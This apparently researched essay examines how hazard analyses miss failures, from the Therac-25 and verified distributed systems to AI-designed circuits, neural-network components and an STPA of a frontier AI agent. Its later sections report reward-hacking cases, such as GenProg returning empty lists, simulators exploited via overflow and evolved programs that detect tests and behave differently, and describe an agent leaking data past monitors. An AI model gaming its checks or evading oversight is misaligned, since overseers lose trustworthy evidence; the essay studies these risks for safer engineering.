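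Lisagor and colleagues want an explicit model adequacy argument in the safety case, the document in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use. The argument should give reasons to believe that the modelling method suits this type of system, that the people who built the model had the right training and followed the method, and that the method has worked on similar systems before. It should also include a log of the assumptions, each with a justification. They call such arguments currently weak because some of the claims had little evidence behind them.

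For the pressure tank, the log might include the assumption that the wall is always at least 5 millimetres thick. At that thickness, the stress at normal pressure is 100 megapascals, a quarter of what the steel can bear. The justification could be a yearly ultrasonic measurement at the places where corrosion is most likely. The entry depends on somebody choosing those places well, and it is valid only until the next measurement is due. If the inspector finds that the wall is only 4 millimetres thick, the engineers cannot go on using the analysis until they have repaired the wall or justified a lower limit.

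## What have real analyses missed, and was it outside the model?

An analysis can miss a cause of harm because the model does not include it, as with the corroded tank. People can also miss a cause that the model includes, because they stop searching too early or lose track of it after finding it. Accident investigators rarely ask which of these happened, so the answer is often a judgement made in hindsight.

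### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died.

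AECL had analysed the machine with a fault tree in March 1983. Its analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They counted a computer error only if faulty hardware or a random disturbance, such as an alpha particle, caused it. They gave one box in the tree, "Computer selects wrong energy", a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and the computer selecting the wrong mode 4 × 10⁻⁹. They didn't justify either number.

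Programming errors did contribute to the accidents. Several software tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which task used it first, a problem called a race condition. In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator corrected the treatment settings so quickly that the machine acted partly on the old ones.

A full search of the 1983 tree would have listed the wrong energy as a possible event, because the tree already had a box for it. The search could not have found the race condition, because the analysts had excluded that whole class of causes. This judgement follows directly from their assumptions. The exclusion also made the wrong-energy event look negligible, so a reader of the tree had little reason to investigate it.

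An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had related software errors. Nobody noticed them until after the Therac-25 accidents, because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks, devices that block unsafe operations, prevented injuries. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these interlocks in the Therac-25. An overdose on the Therac-20 required both a software error and a failed interlock, but on the Therac-25 the software error alone could be enough. If the analysts had included one broad fault, "the software does something wrong", a search would probably have listed it by itself as a minimal cut set.

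After the accidents, AECL's engineers similarly treated any combination of software faults as a single event and gave software events a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*. A single rate for every kind of software error is hard to justify, but a fault tree can show which failures need a backup even if the rate is wrong.

A consultant also inspected the code that selected the energy and the code that moved the electron beam to spread the dose. The consultant found no path to a wrong result, but the code was so complex and the time so short that this gave little confidence. AECL added independent hardware interlocks for both functions anyway, which can protect patients even from software errors nobody has identified.

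### A wet runway and a false touchdown

Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents involve flawed software requirements, such as requirements that omit something or mishandle environmental conditions.

The landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 is a well-known example. Thrust reversers and spoilers (panels on the wings) slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air. The A320's software therefore released them only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers required weight on both main landing gear legs, while the spoilers required either that or fast-spinning wheels.

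The aircraft landed fast in Warsaw, in rain and with a tailwind. Its right leg touched down first, and water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning up normally. About nine seconds passed before the left leg touched down and the spoilers and reversers could deploy. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also mentioned the design of the braking system.

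The software met its specification, so a proof comparing the two would have succeeded. The engineers wrongly assumed that an aircraft on the runway would quickly load both landing gear legs or spin its wheels. A model checker could have found the delay only if the model allowed an aircraft to be on the ground while its sensors indicated otherwise. If the engineers built their assumption into the model, the cause of the delay was outside it. This judgement is about the specification and doesn't depend on what other safety analyses the manufacturer carried out.

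NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its landing on 3 December 1999, probably failed for the opposite reason, because its software registered a touchdown too early. Sensors in the legs were supposed to detect the ground so that the software could switch off the engines. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded that the legs had probably jolted these sensors while unfolding, about 1,500 metres above the surface. The software would have stored the brief false signal and switched off the engines when it began checking for touchdown at 40 metres. The lander would then have fallen the rest of the way. The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so the board could not confirm this.

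Engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals as the legs unfolded. The software was supposed to ignore such signals, but its written requirements did not describe this event, and the programmers did not account for it properly.

A model that included the legs, the sensors and the software could have exposed the problem. A model checker would have returned a trace with no faults, like the one for the pressure tank's calibration mode. The necessary knowledge existed, but it probably wasn't all in one model that a program could search. This is again a judgement, because the board was investigating the loss rather than testing analysis methods.

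### When the drawing is wrong or incomplete

Of the five gaps between a model and a real system, the one between the drawing and what people build is the hardest to find by studying the design. *How to prevent disasters* (Jackson, 2010) gives the example of two walkways that collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, killing 114 people. In the original design, the beams of the upper walkway supported only that walkway. The builders changed the arrangement so that the same beams also carried the walkway below. Searching the original drawing could not have revealed the extra load, because the drawing did not contain it.

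The US Chemical Safety Board has investigated accidents in which analysts worked from incomplete descriptions of a plant. In one case, workers pumped oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, using an emergency power supply that was missing from the plant's diagrams. At BP's refinery in Texas City, the hazard analysis did not consider start-up, and an explosion during start-up killed 15 people in 2005. At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the analysis did not identify a type of corrosion caused by sulphur, which thinned a pipe until it ruptured in 2012 and caused a large fire, much as in the imaginary example of the corroded tank.

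Some of these causes were foreseeable. Refinery engineers knew about start-up and sulphur corrosion. A search of the existing analysis would still have missed both, but analysts could have found them by asking better questions about what to include.

### Sixteen bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for problems that proofs had missed in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The prototypes' developers had written formal proofs that the programs follow their protocols, the rules for keeping the copies consistent, and a computer had checked every step.

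Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it, and disturbed the network and the files to see how the systems would respond. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, appeared in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under certain conditions, the tools could accept an incorrect program. |
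| Interface with unverified code | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely saved the new one. |

The interface connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. The specification, the interface and the supporting tools are usually only a few hundred lines long, but they contain many of the developers' assumptions about the rest of the system. Nine of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang.

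Chapar's developers, for example, used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but their program sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. In one test, a client stored the value "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". The network delivered the first message again, so the stored value went back to "NA". Another client could then see the reply to a request but not the request itself.

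In Verdi, available memory was a missing variable, like the thickness of the tank's wall. If a server had been offline while the others handled more than 500,000 requests, another server had to collect everything it had missed. The function that did this ran out of memory, and the server doing the collecting crashed. Verdi's tools had generated the function from verified code, but the proof covered the function's results and not how much memory it needed.

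IronFleet's specification did not require the program to ignore repeated requests. The program correctly ignored them anyway, so its behavior did not reveal the omission. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the guarantee they were proving. They added a comment to the code saying so. It is debatable whether this was a bug, but someone relying on the proof could easily have expected it to cover repeated requests.

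A fuller search would not have found the 13 bugs in the specification and the interface, because the developers had already completed their proofs. The three bugs in the tools are different, because an unreliable checker can give a wrong result even if the model is perfect. This is an inference from where the bugs were, and Fonseca and colleagues did not sort them this way.

The results are encouraging for the verified part. The researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs in a study that took more than eight months, and found none. They found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature systems without such proofs. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and they found no interface bugs in it.

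Fonseca and colleagues did not measure how much verification helps compared with other uses of the same effort. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2017) objected that the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, and that they could not tell how many bugs they had missed.

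They then built tests for the parts around the verified code, and these tests can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One method is to damage a program deliberately and verify it again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification probably lacks a requirement. This works well for features that programmers included but nobody specified, as in IronFleet. It can't reveal a requirement that both the programmers and the specification's writers overlooked.

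Antithesis, a software company, describes a similar problem in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, which is about the protocol that Verdi uses. The company considers a formal specification a very good starting point, but writes that such specifications are rarely complete and that the finished code depends on the programmers' own assumptions.

### Three analyses of one door

One of Leveson's textbook examples has a dangerous power source behind a door. When someone opens the door, a controller must switch off the power. Jackson used the same example to show how a program can check such a design. He wrote three descriptions:

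- A contains the assumptions about the surroundings, such as that a sensor registers when the door opens.
- S is the specification of the controller, which must switch off the power when the sensor registers an open door.
- R is the requirement that nobody touches the power source while it is live.

The program then checks whether the first two guarantee the third:

A ∧ S ⇒ R

Jackson's tool, Alloy, looks for a counterexample by trying every case up to a chosen size. It found one immediately, because Jackson had not specified how the system starts. The power could already be on, with the source exposed, before anybody opened the door. He added the assumption that the system starts with the power off and the source covered.

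Alloy then found a second counterexample, in which someone opened the door and touched the source before the controller could react. Jackson added the assumption that nobody touches the source within one step of opening the door. After that, Alloy checked 2,366 cases and found no more problems.

These counterexamples came from Jackson's own draft, so they do not show what was missing from Leveson's analysis. They do show that a checker can reveal an omission that makes the model allow states it should rule out. When Jackson forgot to specify the starting state, the model allowed extra starting states, one of which led to harm. If he had forgotten a second door, the model would have contained no behavior involving that door, so Alloy could not have found a failure involving it.

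The second correction changes an assumption about people without making the controller any faster, so the engineers still have to measure how quickly a person can reach the power source.

Jackson lists the possible reasons a tool finds no flaws. The model may contain a false assumption, omit an interaction, state the wrong requirement or contradict itself. The tool may have checked too few cases or have a bug. The remaining possibility is that the system is safe.

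Ladkin does not list the features that Jackson missed and Jan Sanders later found, so it is unclear whether Jackson's model could have expressed them. But Sanders found them by describing the system again with another method, rather than by running Alloy for longer. The three analyses cover one small example, and there is no definitive list of what they should have found, so none of them has a known miss rate.

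Jackson also describes a case where the problem was already in the model. Tokeneer controls access to a secure room with cards and fingerprints. The company Praxis developed it for the US National Security Agency to demonstrate careful software engineering. Praxis's engineers wrote a formal specification of about 120 pages but reasoned about the design informally.

Jackson's group found a mistake in the rules for unlocking the door when it began translating the specification into Alloy. If a user withdrew their card after the time limit, the system did not check the timer. The mistake was in the existing specification, so a thorough search could have found it earlier if the translation was accurate.

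### Catch rates at a distillation unit

Researchers need to count both the hazards an analysis catches and those it misses to find out how often it succeeds. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* argues that people who call such analyses incomplete have no sound basis for the claim, because researchers have done little scientific evaluation of the methods. It proposes measuring the methods' reliability, validity and coverage.

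Taylor studied completeness at a chemical plant in his 1981 report. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) reports catch rates for a new unit at Grindsted Products, a Danish company. The unit separated methanol from another chemical, and the main danger was that methanol would escape and catch fire.

They started with a HAZOP of each part of the plant. They next did an action error analysis, going through every step of the operating instructions and considering what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. They then used a checklist based on about 2,000 accidents, and finally the checks of the plant's safety officer. The table shows how many of the hazards visible in the diagrams they had found after each stage.

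| Stage | Hours of work | Total share found |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 25 | 35% |
| Action error analysis | 45 | 99% |
| Accident checklist | 1.5 | 99.5% |
| Safety officer's checks | 24 | 100% |

The analyses on paper found about 200 of these hazards. The team found about 20 more while preparing the finished unit for operation, and no one could have identified any of those from the diagrams. The paper analyses had therefore found about 91 per cent of the roughly 220 known hazards, which Taylor and colleagues round to 90.

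The HAZOP team did not yet have the operating instructions, which may partly explain why its result looks poor. The HAZOP often missed valves that an operator might open by mistake or leave open after an earlier step. Its tables described disturbances in the plant and had no place to record what the operator was supposed to do. About 130 hazards were therefore visible in the diagrams but missing from the HAZOP. The tables probably could not express many of these hazards, so more time with the same tables might not have helped much.

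The 20 later hazards and other problems during start-up had several causes:

- Someone had installed the drain taps so that hot water would hit another pipe and splash the operator. The drawings did not show the layout in enough detail to reveal this.
- Someone had fitted a mixing valve backwards. Several engineers examined it without noticing, because it looked correct.
- A sensor on a weighing machine stopped the filling of a drum when the pointer reached 100 kilograms. Residue left in the pipe then pushed the pointer to 107, past the sensor. If the operator pressed the button again, the filling continued and the sensor no longer stopped it.

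The most serious problem was that a single failure in the controller's output could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had found this problem before, but only in general terms. The written instruction for correcting it was ambiguous, other changes seemed to reduce the danger, and nobody finished the fix. A search of a model that included the controller's output and the valve would have found the problem again, and Taylor and colleagues cite the case as an example of the value of automatic analysis. They recommend repeating the analysis after every safety improvement.

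Taylor and colleagues calculated the 90 per cent figure by assuming that they now knew all the hazards, although the plant had only just started operating. They called their work a "Half Term Report" and wrote that only several years of operation would show how successful it had been. If those years had revealed another 80 hazards, for example, the catch rate would have fallen to 200 out of 300, or 67 per cent.

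The figure also gives every hazard the same weight. A team could find 90 per cent of the hazards but only half of the expected loss if it misses the most dangerous ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of the expected loss that an analysis identifies, but they did not calculate it. They also excluded repairs and maintenance from the analysis and judged their own work, so their result may not apply to other plants.

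### Why accidents give no miss rate

When engineers find a hazard on paper, they may remove it by changing the drawing, and nobody hears about it again. During the HAZOP, Taylor's team swapped the positions of an inspection window and a splash trap on a drawing, which took less than a minute. They thought the original arrangement might have broken the window, but that it was more likely harmless. Hazards caught this way are therefore hard to count, and some would never have caused an accident.

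Accident records don't include the hazards that engineers caught, so they can't show how often an analysis works. If each missed hazard has a one in ten chance of causing an accident, and investigators have recorded six accidents, engineers probably missed about 60 hazards. With the same six accidents, they could have caught 40 per cent of 100 hazards or 99 per cent of 6,000.

Counting accidents also exaggerates the share of hazards that lie outside the model. Suppose a group of designs has 1,000 hazards, and the models can express 900 of them. A good search finds 890 of those, and engineers remove them. That leaves ten hazards inside the models and 100 outside, so the share outside rises from 10 to 91 per cent. A better search would raise it further, so a collection of accidents with out-of-model causes can be a sign that the search is working well.

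Authors also tend to choose examples that teach clear lessons, which is partly why the Therac-25 and Mars Polar Lander accidents became famous. An accident with an ordinary, well-understood cause is less likely to appear in a textbook.

Two teams can better estimate how many hazards have been missed by analysing the same design separately. If the first team finds 60 hazards and the second finds 50, with 30 on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If the teams work independently and all hazards are equally easy to find, the second team has probably found about half of all the hazards, so the total is about 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are still undiscovered. But if both teams use the same incomplete drawing or share a false belief, they will tend to miss the same hazards, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

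## Would the methods work on designs made by AI?

Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes an electronic circuit that a program found by trial and error. The circuit worked partly for reasons that do not appear in its logic diagram.

### Thompson's tone detector

The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by putting out a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip on which software can change what each small logic cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. The program could use 100 cells in one corner, with no clock or other timing parts. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, far less time than one cycle of either tone, and many people thought the task was impossible.

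1. The program generated 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure the corner.
2. It loaded each setting onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of the tones. A setting scored higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two tones.
3. It kept the best setting and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly changing settings, with a preference for those that had scored well.
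4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The final circuit appeared perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then held cells at a constant output to find which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

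### What a search of the logic diagram would miss

Suppose engineers give a model checker this circuit's logic diagram. Each cell has one possible fault, an output that sticks at 0 or 1, and the top event is a wrong output from the circuit. The program can prove that a fault in an unconnected cell makes no difference, because no wire leads from that cell to the circuit's output. Many model checkers remove such cells before they start, to save time.

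One of those faults is enough to cause the top event on the real chip. The fault model includes that fault, but the system model lacks the physical connection through which it acts.

*Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, a later article on the same circuit, reports that a digital simulation of it never worked, even with many different time delays, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. If engineers had checked the logic diagram against the circuit's intended function, they would probably have found that the circuit as drawn should not work, which would have warned them that the model was wrong. They would get no such warning from a model that predicts normal behaviour correctly but gets the effect of a fault wrong.

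The investigators found that the unconnected cells lie beside signal paths where small delays matter, but they could not fully explain how the circuit measures time. While the input is high, the circuit settles into a fixed state and shows no activity. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. One guess is that some part of the chip slowly gains or loses electric charge.

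Engineers could still answer one important safety question without understanding the whole design. Every high input returns the logic to the same known state, so the circuit is very unlikely to work for months and then misbehave because of something that built up inside it.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the roughly 10°C range the chip had experienced during the experiment, but made mistakes outside that range, when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best design to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

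Human engineers avoid most of these problems by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts interact. Thompson points out that they have to, because nobody could design a circuit on paper while considering every electrical effect in every piece of silicon and metal. These restrictions also help hazard analysis. A logic diagram is a good model of an ordinary digital chip partly because the chip's designers avoided arrangements that the diagram could not represent.

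### Designs that exploit a simulator

Thompson's program tested its designs on real hardware, so the designs could rely on physics that a logic model omits. A program that tests designs in a simulator can produce designs that rely on the simulator's errors.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from researchers, including one from 1997 in which Feldt used an evolutionary program to design software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The program quickly produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Its designs used a braking force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing.

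If engineers looked for excessive force with the same simulator, they would find none. An independent calculation of the force, or a test with a real cable, could expose the mistake.

Optimisation makes such mistakes more dangerous than they would be in ordinary engineering. For illustration, assume that a simulator wrongly gives a perfect score to one design in 100,000. An engineer who picks a single design at random is unlikely to choose one of these. But the chance that a program finds at least one among a million random designs is:

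1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

If the program keeps the highest-scoring design, it will almost certainly end up with a faulty one, because the search concentrates on designs where the model is wrong.

Programs that write or repair software can exploit weak tests in a similar way. GenProg, an evolutionary program for fixing bugs, had to repair a sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. A formal proof would not have helped if the specification, too, had required only ordered output. The specification would also have needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

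### Processors written by language models

Recent AI systems usually design hardware more conventionally. Agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through many steps, write the processor's design in a hardware description language. Standard software then turns the design into a circuit, as it does for human engineers.

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent made by their company, Verkor. They gave it a 219-word document asking for a simple processor with a common clock and a five-stage pipeline, which handles instructions like an assembly line. In 12 hours the agent produced several versions, each with a complete layout. According to the design tools, the processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the target of 1.6. Krishna and colleagues do not report manufacturing the chip.

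This design is much easier to explain than Thompson's. The agent wrote a proposal that gives the purpose of each stage, tested every module separately, and wrote reports on the bugs it found. In one case, it traced a wrong value to an instruction that the processor should have discarded after a jump.

The agent checked the whole processor by running test programs on it and on Spike, an existing simulator for the same instruction set. It compared their register values (registers are the processor's small internal stores) and their reads and writes to memory. Because other people wrote Spike, this could reveal places where the agent had misunderstood the instructions. But the comparison covered only the programs the agent ran, and Spike simulates instructions rather than wires and voltages.

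The agent's explanations were not always reliable. It sometimes treated the hardware description as ordinary software that runs line by line. In one case, it wrongly concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the circuit. Reports from the timing tools eventually corrected these errors.

Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, started with BOOM, a processor core that researchers had developed for more than a decade. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found bottlenecks, changed the design and tested the results without human help. In less than a month, they produced a core that ran a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast and took up 33 per cent more area. A database records each version's parent, a description of the design and its results, so researchers can trace where a feature came from.

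Cui and colleagues warn that agents will exploit quirks in the evaluation unless people set it up carefully. They therefore ran the tests in an environment that the agents could neither see nor change. For the final check, they ran more than 30 trillion instructions on FPGAs and verified the results.

That is a thorough test by research standards, but a processor that executes a billion instructions per second would finish 30 trillion in just over eight hours. If a hidden error appeared at random about once a week, eight hours of testing would have about a 5 per cent chance of revealing it. The test programs might also never create the conditions that trigger the error.

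In other projects, people are more closely involved. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), engineers guide an agent that divides a processor into parts and tests each one. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person sets the goals and approves the work, while agents write the logic and receive measurements from a real FPGA board. Like Thompson's program, these agents learn from real hardware. But they write conventional logic instead of changing the chip's raw configuration bits, so they have much less chance to use stray physical effects.

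### Do AI designs hide more?

These projects aimed to make working processors quickly, not to compare hidden faults in AI-made and human-made chips. Whether AI designs hide more failure paths is therefore still mostly a matter of argument.

One reason for optimism is that an AI can write a formal model and a proof along with the design. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how this can work for software: a language model writes a program, and a separate tool tries to prove it correct. If the proof fails, the tool can sometimes produce a counterexample, which the language model uses to try again.

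An AI could also repeat the hazard search after every change. In sneak circuit analysis, engineers who started early risked redoing their work when the wiring changed. Repeating the analysis would be much less of a burden if it took a few hours of computing instead of months of skilled labour.

Engineers can also require the AI to use structures they know how to analyse, such as a common clock and separate modules with listed connections. This may make the design less efficient. Thompson thought his circuit probably used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, and the saving came from not having to follow such rules. For a system that can harm people, being able to analyse the design is usually worth the extra silicon.

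Optimisation can even help improve the model, because each time a program exploits a simulator, it shows engineers a mistake they can correct. Feldt's experience with the aircraft brakes led him to propose using evolutionary programs to look for software bugs.

The main concern is that the same AI may write the design, the model and the tests. In *ASIC-Agent* (2025), for example, one system of cooperating agents produces both a chip design and the environment for testing it. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a condition when it designs a chip. If an independent team also has a 10 per cent chance of omitting it from its model, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. If the AI writes the model itself and always repeats its omission, both the design and the model will lack the condition 10 per cent of the time. The proof will then succeed because the design matches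 the incomplete model.

Human teams can share false beliefs too, as they did at the Moerdijk chemical plant. But companies may use the same AI for thousands of designs, so a single blind spot could affect all of them. Using a different AI to model the design may help only partly, because the two AIs' training texts overlap.

A design made by AI may also have no recognisable parts or stated purpose. Fault trees need components, and sneak circuit analysts need to know what a circuit is for. This is a serious problem for circuits like Thompson's and a smaller one for the recent processors, whose modules have names and descriptions. Engineers still have to check those descriptions, because an AI can give a clear reason that is wrong, as the Verkor agent's mistake about lines of code shows.

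Designs may also change faster than people can revise the models of them. An AI can update the parts of a model that come directly from the design, such as a list of connections. But it cannot learn from the design alone that the factory has moved the chip next to a hot motor. People have to keep checking the model's assumptions about the chip's surroundings, and they may not be able to check faster when designs change faster.

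A hazard check can lose its value if the AI optimises against it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives an example with small programs that copied themselves and changed over time. A researcher, Ofria, tested each changed program separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when given the fixed test inputs, but copied quickly elsewhere. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that behaved randomly, so some still passed. He solved the problem by tracking how fast programs copied themselves in their normal environment.

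If an AI keeps changing a design until a hazard search finds few minimal cut sets, it may have removed the hazards, or it may have replaced them with ones that the search's model cannot represent. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping a second analysis, based on a different model, away from the AI until the design is finished.

The methods should work about as well on a conventional processor designed by an AI as on one designed by people, provided that someone else supplies an independent model and checks the assumptions. They would work badly on a freely optimised circuit, no matter who or what ran the optimisation.

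### Neural networks as components

The system under analysis may contain a neural network. A self-driving car, for instance, uses networks to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles in camera images. Developers train these networks on examples instead of writing rules for recognising a pedestrian, and the training sets the values of a huge number of internal connections.

An ordinary fault model does not suit such a component. A relay can stick open or closed, and engineers can use repair records to estimate how often this happens. But when a network misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, no part has broken. No parts list explains the error, and no standard catalogue covers the ways it can occur.

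Engineers can prove narrow properties of small networks, such as that a network never gives a certain output while its inputs stay within stated limits. Larger networks are much harder. Many consist of units that either pass on a signal or output zero, so 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive states. Bloomfield and Rushby consider networks of the size used in self-driving cars too large for such proofs. They add that nobody has a formal specification for these networks, and that testing can cover only a small fraction of the situations a car may meet.

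Engineers can still include the network in a fault tree by assuming that it may give any output at any time. This over-approximates the network's behavior, as with the pressure tank's sensor, which can return any value. If the car has no other protection, "the network gives a wrong output" will be a single-fault minimal cut set. Engineers can't learn from this analysis why the network might be wrong, but they can see that the car needs a safeguard.

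Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple safeguards that engineers can analyse by traditional methods. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can use a radar sensor and a simple model of how the car moves. Engineers can make a strong case that it works under limited conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

Such a brake can also cause harm, because it may stop the car suddenly for a harmless object and another vehicle may then hit the car from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a system between the main network and the emergency brake. If the main network identifies an object as a cardboard box that the car can drive over, the added system might treat it as a possible danger and change lanes early. This should make emergency braking less frequent, but the added system also relies on machine learning, so engineers cannot guarantee that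 it will work. The simpler brake remains the final safeguard.

### An STPA of a frontier AI agent

STPA can treat a neural network as one controller among others, without explaining what happens inside it. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an imaginary AI company that uses a language model agent for its own research. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent. Other AI models and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a team of developers can shut the agent down.

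The control diagram also includes the company's staff and its file store. Mylius listed six possible losses and 18 hazards, then focused on the hazard of the agent sending confidential data outside the company. He checked each command in the diagram against STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe.

He worked out four scenarios in detail. In one, the developers detect a problem but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure. This scenario needs no technical fault, and a test of the language model alone would not reveal it. In another, a software bug prevents a reset from working, and nothing confirms whether the reset succeeded.

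Mylius compared his results with an existing outline of a safety case for the same situation, and concluded that STPA made several causes explicit that the safety case should address. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the outline was not meant to cover everything and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He also recommends trying STPA on a real system, with information from its developers to make sure the diagram is accurate.

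Mylius's choice of system boundary also limits the analysis. He placed the internet outside the system, although the agent could search and use web pages, and he left out everything that happens before the company starts using the agent. These limits are reasonable for a demonstration, but a company would need to look beyond them. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some evaluations they had assumed to be isolated were connected to real networks. An analysis can list a path through the real network only if it treats isolation as an assumption that may fail.

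### Tests, design decisions and world models

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that these rely too heavily on tests of the finished system. They say a developer typically argues that a model is safe to release because testing revealed no dangerous behaviour. Engineers, by comparison, consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to record hazards and safety decisions from the start, including decisions about how to train the model.

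The criticism is reasonable, but the advice is harder to follow with a neural network. An aircraft engineer can point to a second hydraulic pump and explain which failure it protects against. An AI developer can explain why a training method should make harmful behaviour less likely, but usually cannot derive the trained network's behaviour from the method. The strongest design decisions may therefore concern the rest of the system, such as which files the AI can read and who can stop it.

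In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose something more ambitious. They want three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

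A proof would be much stronger evidence than a series of tests, because it can cover situations nobody has tried. But its guarantee depends on the world model, just as a list of cut sets depends on the system model, and physics alone cannot supply everything the world model must include.

The proposal is therefore most practical where the surroundings are simple enough to describe and test. For emergency braking, the model must include the car's speed, its distance from an obstacle, the road's condition and a few other quantities. For an agent that can use the internet, the model would have to cover the websites the agent might visit, the programs it might run, and the people who might act on what it writes.
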